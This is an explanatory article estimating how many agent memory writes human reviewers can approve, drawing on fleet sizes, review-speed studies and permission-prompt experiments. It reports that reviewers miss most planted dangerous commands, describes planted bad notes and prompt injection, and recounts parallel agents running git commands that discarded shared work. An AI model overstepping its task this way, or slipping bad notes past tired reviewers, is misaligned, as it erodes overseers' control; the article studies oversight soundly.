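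Users are also well placed to judge the notes. Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each entry matched what the person had said. It rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weak case, someone had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which that person could immediately confirm or correct. The 9 per cent may be somewhat too high, because some entries came from uploaded files that the rating model had no access to.

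Privacy is another reason to leave the review to users, since central review would mean showing their personal data to strangers. By Dash and colleagues' count, 28 per cent of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 per cent contained data in specially protected categories such as health.

None of this helps if users don't know that a write has happened. In Zaman and Hoque's own tests, ChatGPT did not show the "memory updated" notice every time it saved something. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that it lasted only as long as the current conversation, so they would have had no reason to look for a list of saved memories. Another was "unclear if there is a memory function".

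It is less clear whether users want the task. Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to consent before the system created a memory, and to be able to edit and delete memories afterwards. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. That could be more work than approving writes, since the companion might use the same memory in dozens of conversations. Others wanted to be able to inspect and correct the stored memories.

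OpenClaw gives its owner something close to an approval step. One command lists the memories that are candidates for promotion, and OpenClaw's documentation gives a second command that promotes them. An owner who leaves automatic consolidation off can check the list before anything on it reaches MEMORY.md. This step covers only promotions. OpenClaw saves the notes it makes before each compression straight to disk.

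People may also be less willing in practice than they are in interviews. Only 25 of Dash and colleagues' 80 participants ever asked ChatGPT to change its memory, which suggests that most people don't actively manage it. More might respond if the assistant asked them, since answering takes less initiative. None of these studies had people approve every write for weeks, so there is no measurement of how long they would keep reading the notes before they began to accept them all.

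## Estimating the writes of many agents at once

Fifty agents that run around the clock and each propose one note an hour would produce 1,200 candidate writes a day. Thirty thousand agents would produce 720,000. Both fleet sizes are close to real ones, but the hourly rate is an assumption. The total also depends on which agents are allowed to write and on whether a reviewer sees the same note once or ten times.

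### The formula

A fleet is a group of agents that one person or organisation runs at the same time. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent. The daily total is

candidate writes per day = (agents running at once × active hours per day × writes per agent-hour) − forbidden writes − merged duplicates

Forbidden writes are notes that a rule stopped agents from proposing. Merged duplicates are proposals that software combines before a reviewer sees them.

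Suppose forty agents work six hours a day and would each propose one note an hour, which makes 240 notes a day. If ten of the agents are only allowed to read, the total falls to 180. If software then merges a third of those into other proposals, 120 reach the reviewer.

### Measuring each factor

The number of agents running at once is easy to overstate, because many agents run only briefly. A fleet that launches 1,000 agents in a day for six minutes each uses 100 agent-hours, about as much as four agents running for 24 hours. If the log records when each agent started and stopped, the operator can add up the running times and use the total in place of the first two factors.

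Without such a log, the operator has to estimate active hours, and open sessions are a poor guide to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, the median stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds. Only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. An agent in an open session may therefore spend much of the day waiting for its user. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stops is active at least eight times as long as one that works only while such a user is there.

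The best source for writes per agent-hour is a log from the fleet itself. The coding-agent rates given earlier range from at most 2.5 writes per active hour, when the agent chooses what to save, to 87, when software records every finished step. A fleet may produce fewer writes per agent-hour than a single agent because nobody is there to correct most of its agents. The rate may also be zero if automatic memory is off. Anthropic turns off Claude Code's automatic memory by default in most sessions on self-hosted infrastructure, and a start-up option called bare mode also disables it.

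To find the number of forbidden writes, the operator can run the same batch of tasks with and without the rule and compare the counts. To find the share of duplicates, a person can group a few hundred proposals by the claim they make and compare the number of groups with the number of proposals. Both subtractions apply only if the hourly rate comes from agents that were free to write and whose proposals nobody had merged. Otherwise the rate is already reduced, and subtracting would count the reduction twice.

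### Two public fleet sizes

One engineer can now run several dozen agents at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude Code to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Over eleven days, he ran about 50 "dynamic workflows", which were loops in which some agents wrote code, others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections.

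Sumner reports 64 agents running at once, with 16 in each of four worktrees (separate working copies of one code repository). The 50 workflows are not a count of simultaneous agents, because they were mostly successive phases of the project, such as translating the files, fixing compiler errors and getting the tests to pass. Fifty agents is still a fair round number for a fleet under one engineer.

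The largest public figure comes from Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure excludes any agents on the company's other platforms. Neither article gives the number of agents that keep memory between sessions, so the totals below assume that all of them do.

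| Fleet, running 24 hours a day | At 0.1 writes per agent-hour | At 1 (assumed) | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 64 agents | 154 | 1,536 | 15,360 |
| 30,000 agents | 72,000 | 720,000 | 7,200,000 |

All three rates are assumptions, but the Bun project offers a rough check on them. Its agents made 6,502 commits (saved sets of code changes) in eleven days, or about 0.4 per agent-hour if 64 agents had run the whole time. At one note per agent-hour, they would have written more than twice as many notes as commits, which seems like a lot for agents that save only what they judge useful. For narrow, repetitive work, the true rate may lie between the rates in the first two columns.

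A system that saved every step would produce far more writes than the last column shows. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, Mint reports. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour on average. Storing every decision as a memory would mean more than 32 million writes a day.

In Anthropic's monitoring, software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 cases a week go to a person. If people had to approve every memory write, and each agent wrote one note per hour of work, they would have about five million notes a week to judge.

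Smaller fleets can also accumulate many agent-hours. In a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine parallel agents worked for 800 hours in total and shared their findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At one note per agent-hour, they would have left 800 notes for a reviewer.

Daily totals also hide how uneven the work is, as in Helwig's project. Sumner's published hourly counts for the project show an average of about 25 commits an hour over eleven days, but the busiest hour had 695, or 28 times as many, and some hours had none. Memory writes would probably follow a similar pattern, since agents that are busy changing code also have more to record.

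### One shared store or many separate ones

If fifty agents keep separate stores, giving them all a note about the Redis server takes fifty writes and, under per-write approval, fifty decisions. With a shared store, it takes one write and one decision, but a false note that the reviewer approves misleads all fifty agents.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a repository's worktrees share a Claude Code memory folder only if they are on the same machine. Sixty-four ordinary sessions in four worktrees on one server would share one folder. If the same sessions ran on 64 cloud machines, they would have 64 folders, and a note saved in one would not reach the others.

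Agents that share a memory folder may propose the same note. Agents that start together load the same MEMORY.md index, and an agent won't see notes the others add after that until it opens the folder again.

Claude Code loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. It still saves edits that take the file past that limit, but leaves the excess lines out of the next conversation. If fifty agents sharing an index each saved one note an hour, with one line per note, they would fill 200 lines in four hours. When the file nears the limit, Claude Code prompts the agent to shorten it by merging entries or dropping stale ones. Busy agents sharing a folder would therefore also produce writes that merge or delete entries.

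Parallel agents can also undo each other's work. About two minutes into one run, several of Sumner's agents used git commands that set aside, restored or discarded changes across an entire shared working copy. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy, so Sumner changed the instructions to allow git only for committing specific files. Agents that rewrite a shared memory index could collide similarly if one saved an old version over another's new entry. The log would then include both writes, although only one remained in the store.

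### Which agents may write

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Barring sub-agents from writing memory can reduce a fleet's total writes considerably, because there may be several of them for every main agent. Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan sub-agents, which search and read code, cannot use the tools for writing and editing files, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The general-purpose sub-agent can use those tools. Hermes appears to keep all its sub-agents from writing memory.

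The Bun project shows how much such a rule could reduce memory writes. While fixing compiler errors, the 64 agents formed 16 loops of four. In each loop, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the changes and one applied the reviewers' corrections. The table applies three possible memory rules to this arrangement, assuming one note per agent-hour around the clock.

| Agents allowed to write memory | Number of agents | Candidate writes per day |
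|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1,536 |
| All except the reviewing agents | 32 | 768 |
| Only the agents that apply corrections | 16 | 384 |

The real saving would be smaller than the table suggests. A Claude Code sub-agent returns a summary to the main agent that started it, and the main agent may save a note based on that summary. Some of the forbidden writes are therefore made by the main agent instead. This can still help the reviewer, because a main agent that has read ten summaries can put what they have in common into one note. But that note takes longer to check, because the evidence for it is in ten other transcripts.

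A developer can also give a sub-agent its own memory. Claude Code keeps this memory in a separate folder from the main agent's, and doesn't load the main agent's notes into a sub-agent unless it is a fork, which starts with a copy of the main conversation. According to a third-party guide, *Agent memory*, Claude Code names the folder after the sub-agent, so ten copies of a sub-agent called "code-reviewer" would appear to share one store, at least on one machine. Anyone who logs only the main memory folder will miss writes to the sub-agents' folders.

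### Approval prompts that reach nobody

The ordinary permission prompt pauses the software before it edits a file so that the user can approve the change. Teams can use it to approve memory writes only if someone is there to answer. Claude Code doesn't show these prompts for sub-agents that run in the background, according to dak-dev's *Agents*, an independent guide from April 2026. Instead, the user grants permissions before the sub-agent starts, and Claude Code refuses anything they don't cover.

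No one approves the writes individually. If the user has allowed edits to the memory folder in advance, Claude Code saves every note without anyone reading it first. If not, it refuses every note, and the fleet may lose what its agents learned. A log of saved notes would show zero writes in that case, even if the agents had proposed many, so the estimate has to include refused proposals.

Even when a user is present, Claude Code no longer asks for approval before most actions. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's list of what this model blocks includes prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads) and attempts by the agent to go beyond its task. The model would probably not block a note that is merely wrong. Users can still write rules that make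 Claude Code ask before particular actions, but if a background sub-agent asked, presumably nobody would be there to answer.

A fleet therefore needs a queue outside the agents' sessions, where notes can wait until a reviewer has time. Gemini CLI's inbox and memorywire's pending entries both work this way. The agents can keep working in the meantime, but without the notes still in the queue.

### Ten proposals for one note

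Agents that work on the same project often come across the same facts. If ten agents read a configuration file and each proposes a note about it, a reviewer has ten notes to judge. The repetition shouldn't make the reviewer more confident, because all ten notes rely on the same file and would all be wrong if it were out of date.

The number of duplicates grows with the number of agents that see the same material. Suppose that k agents read a file and each has a probability p of proposing the same note about it, independently of the others. Then

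- expected proposals = k × p
- probability that at least one agent proposes the note = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Agents that read the file | Expected proposals | Chance that the note is proposed at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 50 | 5 | 99% |

Going from ten agents to fifty multiplies the reviewer's work by five but raises the chance that at least one agent catches the fact only from 65 to 99 per cent. Beyond fifty, extra agents add almost nothing except duplicates. These percentages also assume that the agents choose independently, which is optimistic. Agents that run the same model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice, so either many propose the note or none does. The expected number of proposals stays the same, but more of them are duplicates.

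Claude Code avoids some of this repetition by not saving what it can work out from the code or what is already in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file. Most duplicates in a Claude Code fleet would therefore probably come from instructions that many agents receive. For example, if all 64 agents had treated Sumner's ban on certain git commands as a correction worth remembering, they would have proposed 64 copies of one rule. An operator can prevent this by putting the rule in CLAUDE.md before the agents start.

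Software can merge duplicates before review, but two agents seldom use exactly the same words, so the software has to compare meanings. It may then combine "the API tests need Redis" with "the API tests no longer need Redis", and the reviewer will see only one of two contradictory notes. It helps if the merged proposal keeps each original wording and its source, so the reviewer can see whether ten agents read the same file or one read the file while another watched the tests fail without Redis. The second case gives some real support to the note that the tests need Redis.

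Agents can also settle shared facts before the main work begins. Before translating Bun, Sumner had a workflow determine how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in the computer's memory. Two reviewing agents checked each answer, and the workflow saved the results in one file, LIFETIMES.tsv. After another round of automated review, Sumner read over the material himself. The agents that translated the 1,448 source files could then consult this file, so none of them had to work out the answers again or propose its own note about them.

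## Measuring how many writes a reviewer can judge in an hour

A reviewer can judge about 360 notes an hour by only reading them, or about 12 by checking each one against the original record of the agent's work. Both figures are assumptions, because nobody appears to have published timings of people approving agent memories one by one. Measurements from code inspection, hospital alerts and permission prompts suggest that people often work at close to the faster speed and miss a great deal when they do. A useful hourly figure therefore counts only the notes a reviewer can judge while still catching most of the bad ones.

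### What takes up the time

The time for one decision has five parts:

decision time = reading + recalling the context + checking the evidence + deciding + (time to return to other work / notes in the batch)

Reading is usually the shortest part of judging a write. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, a 25-word note takes about six seconds to read. The reviewer also has to recall the context, which means remembering or working out which task the note came from.

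The time spent checking the evidence varies most, from none to the length of a full test run. Deciding can also take longer than a click if the reviewer has to correct the wording or delete an older note that contradicts the new one.

The last part is the time a reviewer needs to resume their own work. Suppose this takes five minutes. It adds five minutes per note if each note interrupts the reviewer separately, but only 15 seconds per note if the reviewer judges twenty in one sitting. A queue such as Gemini CLI's inbox makes this batching possible, but the reviewer will remember less about notes that have waited for days.

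The estimates below use three review depths. A trace is the full record of messages, commands and results from the session that produced a note.

| Review depth | Assumed time | Notes per hour | What the reviewer does | What they can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | 10 seconds | 360 | Reads the note and decides from memory | Passwords, nonsense, obvious hostile instructions |
| Session check | 1 minute | 60 | Compares the note with the session they are working in | Notes that misstate what the developer said |
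| Trace check | 5 minutes | 12 | Opens the original trace or repeats the test | Notes based on a guess, an old file or a planted claim |

These times don't include the time it takes to return to other work, so they describe a reviewer who works through a batch. A glance allows about four seconds beyond the time needed to read a 25-word note, which is enough to recognise a mistake but not to look anything up.

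### What MemoSync measured

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing per-write approval. Its system proposes memories from a developer's conversation with a coding agent and stores only those the developer accepts. It also lists the memories the agent is about to use, marks where the agent relies on them, and checks afterwards whether the agent followed them.

The researchers recruited 136 people who had used AI coding assistants and excluded four who failed attention checks or didn't complete every session properly, leaving 132 people in three groups of 44. One group had automatic memory, which they could read in summary and change only by asking. Another shared a text file of notes with the agent that both could edit. The third used MemoSync. Everyone built parts of two rental websites over four sessions with the same coding agent.

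| | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring actions per person, such as opening a memory's details | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Control actions per person, such as approving or editing a memory | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |
| How closely stored text matched what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |

After each session, participants filled in two workload questionnaires, one about keeping track of the memory and one about controlling it. The groups' scores did not differ detectably on either, even though the MemoSync group did about ten times as much monitoring as the group with automatic memory. A further statistical test indicated that any difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. The groups also did not differ detectably in the time they spent on the tasks.

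Zhang and colleagues don't report how long people spent on each memory, but their totals rule out some speeds. The whole study took a median of 131 minutes, including the tutorial and questionnaires. If each of the 25.3 control actions had involved a five-minute trace check, the checks alone would have taken 127 minutes. One-minute checks would have taken 25 minutes, which would probably have shown up in task time unless better memories saved about as much time elsewhere. Ten-second checks would have taken four minutes, too little to notice. Most decisions were therefore probably somewhere between a glance and a session check. This is a rough inference, because one memory can involve several actions.

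The conditions also favoured quick decisions. Participants reviewed notes from a conversation they had just had, during the pause between sending a request and the agent starting work. A reviewer who handles notes from fifty agents has neither advantage.

The study can't show how many bad notes the participants would have caught, because nobody planted any. The 88 per cent comes from participants' own ratings of the stored text, so a participant who believed a false note would have rated it highly. Approval alone may not explain the better task scores, since MemoSync also chose which memories to load and checked their use.

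In a smaller trial, nine developers used MemoSync in their own projects for a week, and several wanted fewer confirmations. One had told the agent which naming style to use in code and saw no reason to approve the resulting memory as well. Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches later in the trial. Zhang and colleagues connect this with growing trust, which fits the interviews, but the logs would look similar if the developers were losing interest in checking.

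### How fast people can inspect code

Software engineers have measured the trade-off between review speed and defect detection for decades. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work. After adjusting for developers' ability, they found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

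A large case study of code reviews, published by CM Crossroads, sets a somewhat higher limit of about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suggests that a reviewer who exceeds 1,000 is not really looking at the code. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases. The study also recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, and preferably 200, for no more than about an hour.

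A reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line at 200 lines an hour, and nine seconds at 400. A three-line memory note would take 27 to 54 seconds at those speeds, so one minute is a reasonable assumption for a session check. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on the same note is covering 1,080 lines an hour, slightly above the speed at which the case study assumes that nobody is reading properly.

Memory notes probably take longer per line to review than code if the reviewer is to catch the same share of errors. The functions in a program are related, so understanding one can help a reviewer read the next one faster, whereas consecutive notes in a queue may come from unrelated projects. Much of the evidence for a code defect is also in the code itself, but a note that the API tests need Redis looks the same whether it is true or false, so reading it more slowly doesn't help the reviewer spot an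 error.

The case study's measure of quality is also imperfect. It counts the defects that reviewers found, and a fast reviewer may have found few because the code was good. Kemerer and Paulk's measure is more informative here because it compares the defects found in a review with all the defects eventually found.

### Alerts, repeats and moderation queues

Hospital software interrupts clinicians with alerts, for instance when two prescribed drugs may interact. The clinician reads a sentence or two, decides and goes back to work, much as a developer does with an approval panel. In published hospital logs, the median time clinicians spent on an interruptive alert ranged from about 2.4 to 8 seconds. The ten seconds assumed for a glance is longer than clinicians spend on many of these alerts.

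Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The share was still high in a later study of a single hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where clinicians overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 alerts.

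Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied what drives these decisions. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who had received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. Clinicians who received more than the median number of reminders per visit accepted 15.8 per cent of them, while the others accepted 26.7 per cent.

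Repeated reminders had a separate effect, with acceptance 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in their share. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year. For a fleet, this is a reason to merge duplicate proposals even if the reviewer has time to read them all. After ten notes about one configuration file, the reviewer may be less careful with an eleventh about something else.

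Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were not measurably less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders after their introduction and found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding. But other research they cite found that responses to one alert fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Together, the results suggest that a reviewer can judge many notes in a year without losing attention but may struggle with many at one time, especially repetitive ones. These results are correlations, however, and doctors may have more reasons to decline some reminders for patients who trigger many.

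Fatigue would also lower the acceptance rate for hospital alerts but raise it for memory writes. A clinician who stops reading alerts overrides them, ignoring the warnings. A reviewer who stops reading notes will most likely approve them, because approval clears the queue and rejection may need a reason.

Content moderation more closely resembles the job of a full-time memory reviewer, because moderators judge short items from a queue all day. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described a contractor for Facebook who spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. Facebook had other staff judge a sample of the posts again and set an accuracy target of 95 per cent. Even at the full 30 seconds each, 400 posts take three hours and twenty minutes, so multiplying an hourly rate by eight would overstate how many posts a moderator judges in a day. Unlike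 most memory reviewers, moderators have a written policy to apply and can usually decide from the post alone.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate is ambiguous

Claude Code's permission prompts have the highest published approval rate for an AI agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93 per cent, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Both figures are for single actions, such as running a command, so they don't directly measure how often users approve memory writes. But a user reviewing a memory faces a similar choice between reading a short technical text and clicking to get on with their work.

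An approval rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the reviewer's attention. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, c the share of bad proposals that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f

Three very different reviewers can all approve 97 per cent.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals (b) | Bad ones caught (c) | Good ones rejected (f) | Approval rate | Bad among those approved |
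|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good proposals | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Inattentive, with poor proposals | 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 97% | about 20% |
| Rejects at random | 10% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 10% |

The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Likewise, the rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that Claude Code's requests improved or that its users read fewer of them. The rate also leaves out people who avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

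A low rate is just as hard to interpret. In Helwig's project, triage kept only 31 per cent of the candidate memories, which might reflect strict review or poor extraction. HealthExec's *JAMIA* describes a study of 487 medication alerts in which reviewers judged clinicians' decisions. The clinicians initially overrode 82 per cent of the alerts, but the reviewers later considered only 17 per cent of the clinicians' responses inappropriate. Even if every inappropriate response was an override, about four in five overrides were justified.

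Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and concern the whole task. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound one just to add a detail.

An experiment with a known bad item provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. Testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). A model that screened the same commands blocked 89 per cent of them, so most could be recognised as dangerous from the information available to the software.

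Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Glancing at 50 notes would take a reviewer a little over eight minutes, although the testers saw their prompts in the course of other work. If detection falls similarly in memory review, a reviewer's glances could lose most of their value well within the first hour.

There are reasons to expect memory reviewers to do better. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with automatic screening, and it does not say whether it chose the dangerous command's position at random. But a false memory is often harder to recognise on sight than a dangerous command. A team should not assume that its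 reviewers catch more than 13.6 per cent until it has tested them.

### How to measure it locally

A team can measure its own reviewing speed with its existing queue. The test needs a few hundred notes, a second reviewer for part of the set, and some notes that the team knows are wrong.

The review software records when a reviewer opens each note and when they decide. The clock should keep running while they look at a transcript or run a test, and stop only for breaks. It's best to record each review depth and write path separately, since a session check of the agent's own notes has little in common with a trace check of a consolidation pass. The team can measure how long a reviewer takes to return to other work by timing the gap between their last decision and their next edit.

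For throughput, the mean review time matters more than the median, because a few notes that need a long check can take up most of the hour. If nine notes take ten seconds each and a tenth takes five minutes, the median is ten seconds, which would mean 360 notes an hour. The mean is 39 seconds, so the reviewer will finish about 92.

Next, the team inserts known bad notes. The most realistic ones are real notes with a single change, such as a Redis note with the wrong port number or one with an extra clause telling the agent to skip the login tests. Reviewers should be able to catch some of them from the session and others only from the trace. If a reviewer approves a test note, the software must delete it before an agent can retrieve it, then count it as a miss.

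Test notes should be rare, perhaps one in twenty, because a reviewer who keeps finding planted errors will look harder than usual. Reviewers should know that test notes exist, and managers should not use the results to punish individuals. A reviewer who is worried about their score can catch every test note by rejecting anything doubtful, so the team should also include some notes it has already verified and count how many of those the reviewer rejects.

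A catch rate measured on a small sample is very uncertain. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 test notes has a catch rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. If one note in twenty is a test note, a queue needs 2,000 notes to include 100 tests, which means about 33 hours of session checks. Most teams will have to combine results from several reviewers or several weeks.

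Two people should then judge some of the same notes without seeing each other's decisions. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If two reviewers each approve 97 per cent of notes at random, they will agree on 94 per cent of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means reviewers agree fully, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. In GovMem, a study of agent-memory governance, two reviewers agreed on 78 of 133 items, a kappa of 0.208. Two researchers in the MemoSync study reached 0.83 when they judged whether finished code followed a given memory. Their question was narrower, and they could check the code for the answer. When agreement is low, the team probably needs a clearer rule for what belongs in memory before it tries to speed up review. High agreement doesn't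 prove accuracy, because both reviewers may believe the same false note.

Finally, the team groups the results by time since the reviewer's last break and counts only the periods in which detection stays above a minimum it chose beforehand. The following invented results are for one reviewer who did twenty two-hour sittings of session checks. The note counts exclude the test notes.

| Part of the sitting | Notes judged in all sittings | Test notes caught | Catch rate |
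|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 560 | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Second half hour | 620 | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| Third half hour | 760 | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| Fourth half hour | 900 | 11 of 30 | 37% |

Over all 40 hours, the reviewer judged 2,840 notes, or 71 an hour. If the minimum catch rate is 80 per cent, only the first hour of each sitting counts, and in those 20 hours the reviewer judged 1,180 notes, or 59 an hour. The reviewer's speed rose throughout, so a manager who saw only the number of decisions might conclude that the reviewer was improving with practice.

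The daily capacity changes much more than the hourly rate. In one two-hour sitting a day, the reviewer appears to handle 142 notes, but only 59 of those decisions meet the team's standard. If a second sitting after a long break gives the same results, the reviewer can judge 118 notes a day to that standard. The team has to test that as well, because the reviewer may start the second sitting more tired.

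## Calculating the scale at which per-write approval fails

With an hour of review a day and a minute per note, one person can approve every memory write from up to twelve coding agents that each complete five tasks a day and save one note per task. If software records every finished step instead, an hour covers only about a tenth of one agent's writes. Twelve agents would leave the reviewer no slack for busy days, so about eight is safer.

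### The break-even fleet size

The break-even fleet size follows from the review time, the write rate and the decision time:

break-even fleet size = review minutes per day / (write rate × decision time)

An agent that does five tasks a day and writes one note per task has a write rate of 5. At one minute per note, a person who reviews for an hour a day can cover 60 / (5 × 1) = 12 such agents. The table repeats the calculation for the three review depths and for someone who reviews six hours a day. Capable agents instructed to save what they learn typically make one or two writes per task, while the mean for MemTrace is 110.

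| Review per day | Decision time | 1 write per task | 2 writes per task | 110 writes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 seconds | 72 agents | 36 agents | 0.65 of an agent |
| 1 hour | 1 minute | 12 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 6 hours | 10 seconds | 432 | 216 | 3.9 |
| 6 hours | 1 minute | 72 | 36 | 0.65 |
| 6 hours | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 7.2 | 0.13 |

A result below 1 means the reviewer can't keep up with even one agent. In the last column, an agent that works a little over six hours produces 550 records, which take more than nine hours to review at a minute each. A reviewer can keep up with more than one agent only by glancing at each record, and at that speed probably misses most of the bad ones. The six-hour rows are also optimistic, because a reviewer's attention may fade long before the sixth hour.

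The formula uses the mean decision time, which is 39 seconds for the earlier mix of nine glances to one five-minute check. At that speed, an hour of review covers about 18 agents. A nightly consolidation pass that changes 50 entries raises each agent's writes from 5 to 55 a day and cuts the break-even from twelve agents to 1.1.

Of the three inputs, the write rate needs the most care because it varies by a factor of more than 100 between write paths, while the decision times in the table vary by a factor of 30 and the review times by a factor of six.

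### The same calculation for robots

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem long before AI agents kept notes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Neglect tolerance is the time a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person then needs to get it going again. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can operate ten such robots.

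Suppose a coding agent works for 75 minutes, proposes a note and stops while someone spends a minute reviewing it. Its fan-out is (75 + 1) / 1 = 76. If the agent keeps working while the note waits in a queue, the review no longer adds a minute to its cycle, and the fan-out is 75 / 1 = 75. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, uses this second calculation to estimate that one operator shared by ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

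Fan-out gives 75 agents rather than twelve, with the same write rate and decision time, because it applies to an operator who is present whenever the robots are working. Five 75-minute tasks make 6.25 hours of work a day, so a person who reviews for only one of those hours can handle 75 / 6.25 = 12 agents. The gap is wider for agents that run day and night.

Olsen and Goodrich also explain why people manage fewer robots than the formula allows. Interaction effort increases with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing and can do. A memory reviewer also has to recall more projects as the fleet grows. A longer neglect tolerance doesn't always help. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for longer, but writing the instructions could take more time than it saves. An agent that packs ten findings into one note likewise lowers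 its write rate, but the note may take as long to check as ten short ones.

Waiting reduces capacity further. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to a simulation of one operator supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of delays when the operator lost situation awareness, an up-to-date picture of events. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions. The same reductions would cut twelve agents to about four in the first case and eight in the second. Notes often don't need attention as promptly as drones do, so these figures are only a rough guide to the possible loss.

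A team can also calculate decision time from the number of agents a reviewer keeps up with, much as Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates interaction effort from measured fan-out. If a reviewer with an hour a day keeps up with eight agents that write five notes each, the decision time is 60 / (8 × 5) = 1.5 minutes per note. If the review software records only one minute per note, the other half minute is probably spent switching between projects.

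### Staff for the two fleets

If each agent writes one note an hour around the clock, the fleet of 50 agents produces 1,200 candidate writes a day and the fleet of 30,000 produces 720,000. The table converts these totals into hours of review and the number of reviewers needed if each works six hours a day.

| Decision time | 50 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.3 hours, 0.6 of a reviewer | 2,000 hours, 333 reviewers |
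| 1 minute | 20 hours, 3.3 reviewers | 12,000 hours, 2,000 reviewers |
| 5 minutes | 100 hours, 17 reviewers | 60,000 hours, 10,000 reviewers |

Size brings no saving in review time. At a minute per note, both fleets need one reviewer for every 15 agents.

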